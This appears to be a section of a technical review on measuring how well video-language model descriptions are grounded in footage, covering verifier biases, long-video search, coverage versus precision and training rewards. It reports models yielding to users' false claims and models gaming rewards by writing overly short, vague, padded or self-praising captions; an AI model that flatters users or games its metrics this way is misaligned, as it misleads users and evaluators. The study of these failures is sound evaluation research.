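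Training can also replace one bias with another. *VaPR* (2025), a study of still images, found that training models on preferences between answers reduced their excess of "yes" answers but led them to say "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes this to better perception and reasoning, but the shift towards "no" is weak evidence for that, because a model that had only become more cautious would also say "no" more often.

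Another remedy is to hide the claim from the model that looks at the footage. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, tried this on 40 claims about one animated film. When a small vision-language model received a frame and a claim together, it accepted all 40 claims, including one about a blue car in a film with no cars. Kumar then had the model describe the frame without seeing the claim, and had a language model compare the description with the claim. The language model rejected either all 40 claims or none, depending on how Kumar worded its instructions.

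A small model trained for textual entailment did better. It rejected 11 of the 14 claims from questions with a false premise, and Kumar judged the other three to be true. It also accepted all 19 claims from factual questions, but this is weaker evidence. The system had written those claims from earlier descriptions of the film by the same model that wrote the new description, so the new description would tend to match them. The description is also a reference text, with the usual gaps.

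### Deferring to the user

A model can be more likely to agree with a user who sounds confident. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) had a supposed video expert make a false claim about a clip and ask the model whether it was true. For example, the expert might say that someone poured milk out of a bowl when the clip showed them pouring it in. People rejected 89.6% of the false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rejected 41.0%. Qwen2-VL 7B rejected 37.8% before it was trained to follow instructions and 29.1% afterward, so that training may encourage agreement.

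The main results do not isolate deference to the expert, because they do not include the same false claims without the expert's backing. A model that failed to notice the error would also agree with the claim.

*Flattery in Motion* (Zhou, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. In most of its scenarios, the model answers a multiple-choice question about a video, and the user then doubts or contradicts the answer. The score is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. Across seven scenarios, this averaged 14% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 15% for the 72B version. The researchers chose videos on which the 7B version readily changed its answers, so its figure probably overstates the usual rate.

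Giving the models only a selection of relevant frames reduced the rate by up to 22%. A simpler precaution is not to tell the verifier who made the claim or how sure they are.

### Judging from the words

A verifier can reject a false sentence without using the video if the sentence sounds less likely than the true one. VELOCITI has this problem to some extent. A language model without access to the video rated the correct caption as more plausible in 58% of pairs, and in 68% of pairs where another language model had made up an action in the false caption.

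Saravanan and colleagues also tested the larger LLaVA-OneVision without the video, and its strict score fell to 8%. The wording of the captions could still help the model, because a model that rejects every caption when it has no video scores zero under the strict rule, even if it could have guessed which caption was true.

*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) describes several shortcuts for answering questions about video, including using outside knowledge, ruling out implausible answers, and imagining a scene that happens to fit. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a visual shortcut, in which one striking short clip can make a wrong answer plausible even when the full video contains enough evidence to correct it.

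Pu and colleagues tried to remove such clues from their caption pairs. A model first added an error to a caption, then corrected only that error, so the true and false versions had similar style and length. They also looked for words much more common in either the true or the false captions, removed the 2% of captions with the strongest bias, and repeated this 15 times. They could test for remaining clues by giving a model the captions without the clips and checking whether it did better than guessing.

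In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) tried to create pairs of answers that could not be distinguished using only a transcript. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a long answer about two video segments, then four versions with increasingly serious visual errors, such as wrong colours, gestures or on-screen graphics. Two other models tried to rank all five without the video. The researchers discarded the set only if both models got the exact order right.

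This check is lenient because a model could identify the best answer every time and still pass the set by confusing the two worst. The finished benchmark also retains at least one clue, which is answer length. The longer answer is better in only 41.7% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would be right about 58% of the time, more often than nine of the 17 models in the study.

Changing the video while keeping the prompt the same is a more direct control. Sethuraman and colleagues used prompts that listed the steps of a recipe in their usual order, then asked about the order in the video. They reordered the steps in the video, replaced every frame with black, or used an unrelated video. People always correctly reported that the black video was blank, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 8.5% of the time and GPT-5-nano 56.3%. When the steps were reordered, Gemini got 69.1% right and GPT-5-nano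 24.5%. Across the three conditions, 56% to 70% of each model's errors were the answer that the prompt's wording made most likely.

Another test measured how much Qwen2.5-VL's next-token prediction changed when black frames replaced the real video. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions was 4.27 with a neutral question and 0.48 with a prompt that listed the steps, so the video had little effect on the answer when the prompt listed the steps.

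Replacing the video with black frames could be a routine check on any verifier. If a verifier accepts a claim about the picture when it has the video, it should reject that claim when it sees only black frames. This would catch acceptances based on the claim's wording, but not rejections based on wording, because a verifier has good reason to reject nearly any claim when the screen is black.

### Does a judge need the video?

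One alternative is to have a strong model describe the video once, then give the description to a text-only judge. *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with showing the judge frames. Qwen3 judges received a detailed description by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, while Qwen2.5-VL judges received the frames. All the judges rated answers from 1 to 5.

The first two columns of results give the correlation between the judges' ratings and the intended ones on two sets of answers. The last gives how often a judge rated the correct answer to a question about a long video above a wrong one:

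| Judge | Evidence | First set | Second set | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Description | 0.72 | 0.58 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Video | 0.63 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | Description | 0.73 | 0.61 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Video | 0.77 | 0.65 | 57% |
| Qwen3 14B | Description | 0.69 | 0.58 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Video | 0.80 | 0.69 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Video | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |

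The largest video judges scored highest in tests by Waheed and colleagues, who conclude that video input is crucial. But the largest text judge had only 14 billion parameters, so size could explain the video judges' lead. Among the smaller models, the 4B text judge beat the 3B video judge on all three measures, and the 8B text judge beat the 7B video judge on long videos. The text judges also relied on a much larger model's descriptions of the videos. A fairer test would give the same 72B model either the frames or its own description of them.

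The researchers also trained their own video judges on about 104,000 answers, each written by a model to match a given rating. VideoJudge-7B, the seven-billion-parameter version, did better than its starting model on both sets of answers and on long videos. On the long videos, it rated the correct answer higher 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the starting model.

### Seeing what usually happens

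Even when it has the video, a model may report the usual course of events instead of what happens on screen. When Sethuraman and colleagues reversed a clip of a burning candle so that the wax rose and the candle re-formed, the model described an ordinary candle melting.

They also altered the picture in videos, by inserting objects or changing colours, and the timing, by shuffling frames or cutting out at least eight seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 91.3% of the changes to the picture but only 30.6% of the changes to the timing, compared with 97% for people. Qwen2.5-VL's score for changes to the picture rose from 19% in the 7B version to 56% in the larger 72B version, but its score for changes to the timing stayed at about 3%.

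One test of where a Qwen model loses information about the direction of time used simple classifiers, trained on the model's internal values to tell forward clips from reversed ones. They were right 73% of the time on the vision encoder's output, but only 51–53% of the time in the language model's late layers, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The encoder records something about the direction of time, but the later layers do not keep it in a form that a simple classifier can use.

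The encoder barely captures camera movement. A classifier that used the encoder's output to choose between four movements scored only 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Changing the prompt or the later layers will not recover the missing information. The researchers suggest training models on the order of events and giving them better measurements of motion, but they did not test either remedy.

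### Searching 100 hours of video

A verifier that can judge a short clip correctly may still fail to find the relevant moment in a long video. Islam and Song tested this with seven collections, each about 100 hours long, of YouTube videos such as documentaries, dramas and podcasts. Each question describes two things by their surroundings instead of naming them, and the evidence comes from two separate segments. The verifier must choose the better of two answers. The benchmark has 630 such pairs, and the researchers removed any pair that two weaker models both judged correctly.

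No current model can take in 100 hours at once, so each judge received 128 frames. Software either spaced them evenly or took two from each of the 64 half-minute chunks that best matched the question. Judges also received the sound or transcript from those chunks. These are some of the results for the 17 models:

| Judge | Frames chosen by search | Evenly spaced frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.4% | 71.0% |
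| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.7% | 49.2% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 47.8% | 49.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so VideoJudge-7B's training on short videos did not carry over.

On a sample of 152 pairs, 93.0% of human ratings favoured the intended answer. But people had an easier task than the models because they did not have to search. They received key moments from the right two segments, and underlining showed where the answers differed.

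Models scored higher when given only the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, than when given the full 100-hour collection. Qwen 3.7 Flash dropped from 73.6% with the two segments to 67.5% with the full collection, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 63.9% to 59.5%, and Gemma from 62.9% to 59.7%. Without the search, Gemma lost 13.7 points instead of 3.2. For Qwen 3.7 Flash, narrowing 100 hours to one closes only about a quarter of the gap with people. The model still has to find the right moment within that hour and interpret it.

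The search often failed. The best search model ranked both right segments in its top ten for 37.9% of questions, and at least one of them for 79.0%. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong. In 61% the search had missed the decisive evidence, and in another 15% it had found the right half-minute but neither frame showed the decisive moment. In 16% the judge had the evidence but reasoned badly, and in 6% it misread the picture. The researchers attribute the rest to faulty labels.

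Removing either the frames or the transcript lowered the judges' accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Any judge that started above 57% would therefore still score above the 50% expected from guessing. If the decisive details were only visible in the frames, a judge without them should have done no better than guessing, so this again suggests that the wording contains clues to the answer.

Better search helped most, adding 4.4 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10.5 for Gemma. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% with minimal reasoning and 59.2% with a little more, but further reasoning added only half a point. Sharper frames added 1.3 points. Letting the same model fetch its own evidence from the two correct segments raised its score from 63.9% to 65.9%.

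### Events between two frames

Evenly spacing 128 frames over 100 hours leaves about 47 minutes between them. Taking two frames from a half-minute chunk reduces the gap to about 15 seconds, which is still long for a gesture or a caption. If an event lasts d seconds and the frames are t seconds apart, the chance that a frame catches it is

chance = d / t

as long as d is shorter than t and the event could fall anywhere between frames. With frames 15 seconds apart, a two-second event has about a 13% chance of appearing in one. At one frame every two seconds, the rate in the MiRAGE study, a half-second gesture has a 25% chance.

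In one of Islam and Song's examples, an on-screen label identified a fish as a spiny dogfish, but no frame included the label. The four strongest judges all instead relied on the transcript, which named a different species in an unrelated passage, and chose the wrong answer.

A verifier cannot see an event that falls between two frames. It can sometimes infer the event from the frames on either side, as when a glass is whole in one and in pieces in the next, but it cannot tell whether a man winked between them. If it must answer yes or no in such cases, it has to guess or reject the claim as if the frames contradicted it.

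An "insufficient" verdict, like the one in *MiniVer-V*, would avoid this and could prompt the software to take more frames around the relevant time. When the cited frame does not support a claim, Kumar's system similarly checks the frames five seconds before and after it, though this could still miss something as brief as a wink.

Adding frames throughout the video helps less reliably. Waheed and colleagues found that their judge improved up to about 120 frames and then levelled off, and Kim and colleagues found no consistent gain from higher frame rates. These averages may hide a benefit for brief events, because most claims concern things that stay on screen longer. Grouping claims by how long the evidence is visible would show whether they do.

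### Swapping the answers

A judge that compares two answers can also favour an answer because of its position. Islam and Song ran the benchmark again with the answers in the opposite order. Gemma reversed its verdict in 49.1% of pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 47.5%, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 21.6% and Qwen 3.8 Max in 14.8%. When a pair counted as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 67.8% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 65.2%, which reverses their ranking.

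Saravanan and colleagues found a stronger effect of caption order in an older model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B. When choosing between two captions, it picked the correct one 96.5% of the time if it came second but 28.7% if it came first. The 72B version chose correctly in both orders for 76.0% of pairs, well above the 43.1% it scored when judging each caption separately under the strict rule.

Running every comparison in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of comparisons. Checking claims one at a time avoids the bias, but the verifier then has no second caption to compare against, and its tendency to answer yes matters more.

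## What does a high grounding score leave out?

Precision against the footage doesn't measure what a description leaves out, so a model can score 100% with a few safe statements that omit the main event.

### Measuring what is missing

To calculate coverage, Martin and colleagues reverse the roles in the MiRAGE precision formula, much as ARGUS does for its omission cost:

coverage(R, P) = (1 / |R|) × Σ s(c, P)

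Here R is the set of claims in the reference, |R| is the number of claims in it, P is the description, and s(c, P) is 1 if the description states claim c and 0 otherwise.

A second formula, for attribution, also requires a suitable citation:

attribution(R, P, D) = (1 / |R|) × Σ max s(cᵢ, sentence)

For each reference claim cᵢ, the maximum is taken over only the sentences that cite at least one video known to support cᵢ. A sentence that states cᵢ but cites only other videos gets no credit for it. D records which videos support each claim and which videos each sentence cites.

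Suppose a reference lists five facts about the Notre-Dame fire: the cathedral caught fire, the fire began in the roof space, most of the roof was destroyed, the spire collapsed, and both bell towers survived. One model writes, "A cathedral stands in a city. There are trees nearby." Another writes, "The cathedral caught fire and lost most of its roof. The spire collapsed, but both bell towers survived. A helicopter dropped water." The footage supports everything in both descriptions except the helicopter. The second model's sentence about the spire and towers cites a clip that shows only a crowd.

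| | Safe description | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against the footage | 100% | 80% |
| Coverage | 0% | 80% |
| Attribution | 0% | 40% |

Both formulas divide by the number of facts in a reference, so neither works without one. Attribution also needs someone to record which videos support each fact. If the annotators overlooked a clip in which the spire falls in the distance, a sentence that correctly cites that clip gets no credit. Citing every video in every sentence, which defeats citation precision, also makes attribution equal coverage.

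### Raising precision without describing better

Repeating a supported claim raises precision, as an earlier example showed, and so does adding trivial claims such as "The cathedral is a building". A model can also raise precision by being vaguer. If it cannot determine whether three or four fire engines arrived, "some vehicles arrived" is more likely to be correct than a specific number, but less useful.

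Rewarding precision during training can encourage a model to write short captions. *VersaVid-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model trained with a reward that was a weighted sum of coverage and precision, both measured against reference captions. When the two had equal weight, the model wrote extremely short captions. Its precision on the DREAM-1K benchmark was 48.6%, compared with 35.6% when precision had half as much weight as coverage. Its coverage was almost the same in both cases, at 29.9% and 30.6% respectively.

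F1 rose from 32.9% to 37.0%. The decline in quality appeared only on another benchmark, VidCapBench, where a judge answers questions about each video using the caption. Accuracy there fell from 12.2% to 10.3% and coverage from 80.4% to 76.2%. A score that includes coverage penalizes a caption only for omitting details that the reference lists.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with still images. When the reward was a judge's single score for the whole caption, the captions became much shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. The paper's alternative reward treats hedging as an error if the image supports a definite statement, and adds a penalty when phrases such as "might be" exceed a quota. The quota allows some hedging because "possibly a firefighter" is the better description of a figure too blurred to identify.

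Rewarding coverage instead risks encouraging models to pad their captions. *CapRL++* (2026) uses a length penalty to stop models from adding redundant text aimed at answering more test questions. *VCap* (2026) penalises self-praise in captions, such as "all elements have been described".

### Counting only distinct, informative claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, proposed a remedy for text. CORE selects some of a text's claims before the verifier checks them. It chooses the set that maximises

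Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ measures how informative the claim is. CORE can't keep two claims if one follows from the other. For example, it can keep "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" or "Michael Collins was a pilot", but not both. A minimum share of the selected claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which limits errors introduced by splitting.

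The weight depends on how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only what is true of nearly any subject:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of trivial statements, which for a biography might include "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A trained model estimates the probability P. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 50% has a weight of 0.7, and one with 1% has a weight of 4.6. CORE drops claims that follow directly from the list.

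To test CORE, Jiang and colleagues trained two language models to write trivial or repetitive biographies. They scored these with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the source, and compared them with ordinary biographies by Mistral 7B:

| Biographies | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
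| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies by stating the obvious. In another test, the researchers falsified about half the supported facts in ordinary biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with CORE.

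CORE can also lower the score of ordinary text. On medical answers, where the researchers used a different fact-checking method, it fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. They did not compare the scores with human judgements, so it is unclear whether the drop corrected an inflated score or removed useful claims. Vagueness is still a problem too, because CORE keeps a dull claim unless it overlaps with another claim or follows from the trivial list.

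CORE appears not to have been tested on video descriptions. Martin and colleagues cite it when they recommend removing duplicate claims, but they don't report testing the effect of doing so. A video version would need its own list of trivial statements, such as "The video shows people". It would also have to track when events happen. If "The man jumped" appears twice, the model may have repeated itself or the man may have jumped twice, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which.

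The nearest equivalent for video is the training reward in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*. A verifier checks each claim in a caption against the video. A supported claim gets full credit if it matches a claim in a reference caption and half credit if it does not. Suppose the video supports eight of a caption's ten claims, but only four of those eight are in the reference. The caption's precision against the footage is 80%, but its adjusted precision is 60%. Each reference claim can match only once, so repeating a claim earns at most half credit.

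The reward also caps how much coverage the model can gain from extra details, because it could otherwise raise its score with correct but redundant ones. On DREAM-1K, the full reward produced 48.2% precision and 36.3% coverage, compared with 42.0% and 36.0% for a reward based on ordinary claim precision and coverage. The precision part of the reward alone produced 43.1% precision and 34.6% coverage.

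These results suggest that rewarding both qualities works better than rewarding precision alone. But a valuable detail gets the same half credit as a trivial one if the reference mentions neither, and the references were captions by Gemini 3.0 Pro. If this scoring were used to measure grounding, it would partly penalize correct details that the reference omits, which checking the footage is meant to avoid.

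### Grounded claims can be false

Real footage can accompany a false story. *MiniVer-V* gives the example of a real flood video with a claim that places it in the wrong city and year. If the narrator names the wrong city, a verifier that accepts speech as evidence should mark the claim as grounded even though it is false. A description saying that the narrator names that city would be both grounded and true, which is a good reason for descriptions to attribute doubtful statements to whoever made them.

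In MiniVer-V, the verifier first judges whether a claim is consistent with the video, then uses web search results to decide whether the claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The benchmark has 195 short videos, mostly from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, each with one claim written by an annotator. The correct verdict is "supported" for 97 claims, "refuted" for 39 and "insufficient" for 59. The evidence consists of 1,207 descriptions of frames, 2,847 segments of transcribed speech and 1,456 web results.

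The paper compares five ways of choosing evidence. These results are for Claude Sonnet 4, with macro-F1 averaging the F1 scores for the three verdicts:

| Evidence given to the verifier | Average pieces | Macro-F1 | "Insufficient" claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, with a limit on web results | 27.7 | 0.518 | 25% |
| The three most relevant pieces | 3.0 | 0.466 | 53% |
| Pieces the model selects as it reasons | 9.4 | 0.453 | 5% |
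| Pieces added until the model judges them sufficient | 4.1 | 0.469 | 20% |
| The same, but answering "insufficient" if they never are | 4.5 | 0.510 | 39% |

The last method used roughly a sixth of the evidence and did about as well as using all of it. Its overall lead over the fourth method could be due to chance, but its improvement in recognising "insufficient" claims was statistically significant.

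When the fourth method was run without web evidence, the verifier labeled 134 of the 195 claims (69%) consistent with the video, but it labeled 153 (78%) "insufficient" on whether they were true. Part of this may come from the instructions, under which judging sufficiency requires considering external evidence. Still, the result illustrates how a claim can match a video without being confirmed as true.

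MiniVer-V is a weaker test of whether models can catch reused footage. The annotators wrote the claims after watching the videos, so most claims match the footage, and by the paper's own account, few cases pair real footage with a fabricated story. The web results may also include published fact-checks of the same claim. The first step checks whether a claim matches the video using only written descriptions and transcripts.

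Martin and colleagues suggest accounting for unreliable footage another way, by multiplying each claim's citation score by a weight for the quality of its source. A claim supported only by an AI-generated clip could then count for little. Someone would first have to identify the clip as AI-generated, which the grounding check does not do.

### Claims of absence and refusals

A single frame can confirm that a fire engine was present, but confirming that none appeared requires checking the whole video. Even then, the check doesn't establish that no fire engine came, because one could have arrived off camera.

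A refusal, such as "The videos do not show where the fire began", is a claim about all the available footage, so checking it requires either thorough knowledge of the collection or perfect search and verification. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that MiRAGE does not handle refusals, and their verifiers were not trained on them.

In practice, MiRAGE checks each video separately and keeps the highest score, which is also wrong for refusals. Suppose one clip shows only the crowd, while another shows the first flames in the roof space. The refusal might score 0.9 against the first clip and 0.1 against the second. MiRAGE would keep the 0.9 and accept the refusal, even though the second clip contains the answer.

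Taking the minimum instead would correctly reject it, but the verifier would then have to be right about every video to accept a correct refusal. If it correctly finds no answer in 95% of videos that lack one, and its errors are independent, it would accept a correct refusal about eight videos only 66% of the time.

ARGUE, a text-scoring method that Martin and colleagues adapted for comparison, gives credit for correctly stating that a question cannot be answered from the sources. Their adaptation cannot test this properly because they wrote its questions from reference claims that the videos support. A proper test would need questions that annotators had confirmed cannot be answered from the videos.

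Refusals also need two scores: the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses, and the share of its refusals that are correct. A model that always refuses would get a perfect score on the first. The last method in the MiniVer-V table recognised 23 of the 59 "insufficient" claims, but it gave that verdict 61 times, so only 38% of those verdicts were correct.

### What to report beside precision

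Evaluators should report coverage separately from precision, because a combined score can rise while captions become less useful. They should also describe the reference. If no reference exists, they could list the events the intended reader needs to know about and at least check whether a description missed the main one.

The number of distinct claims helps distinguish a cautious description from an informative one. A description with two claims, both correct, has a precision of 100%, while one with 90 correct claims out of 100 has a lower precision of 90% but contains far more supported information. Reporting the count before and after removing duplicates would also show how much a description repeats itself.

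Readers need to know which videos were used, at what frame rate and resolution, and whether the verifier received sound. Without these details, they cannot tell whether the evidence for a rejected claim was in the speech or between two frames. For a refusal, they also need to know how much of the footage the verifier checked.

The verifier's error rate should be two figures, the share of supported claims it accepts (a) and the share of unsupported claims it rejects (r). If the true precision is p, the expected score is

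score = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 60% of unsupported ones. A description with a true precision of 70% would score 78.5%, and one with a true precision of 90% would score 89.5%. The verifier's errors inflate the weaker description's score and shrink the difference between the two from 20 points to 11.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true precision:

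p = (score + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

With the same verifier, a score of 80% implies a true precision of about 73%. This correction works only if the verifier's error rates were measured on similar claims and footage. Rates measured on planted errors are therefore a poor substitute, and when a model checks its own descriptions, its error rates must be measured separately.
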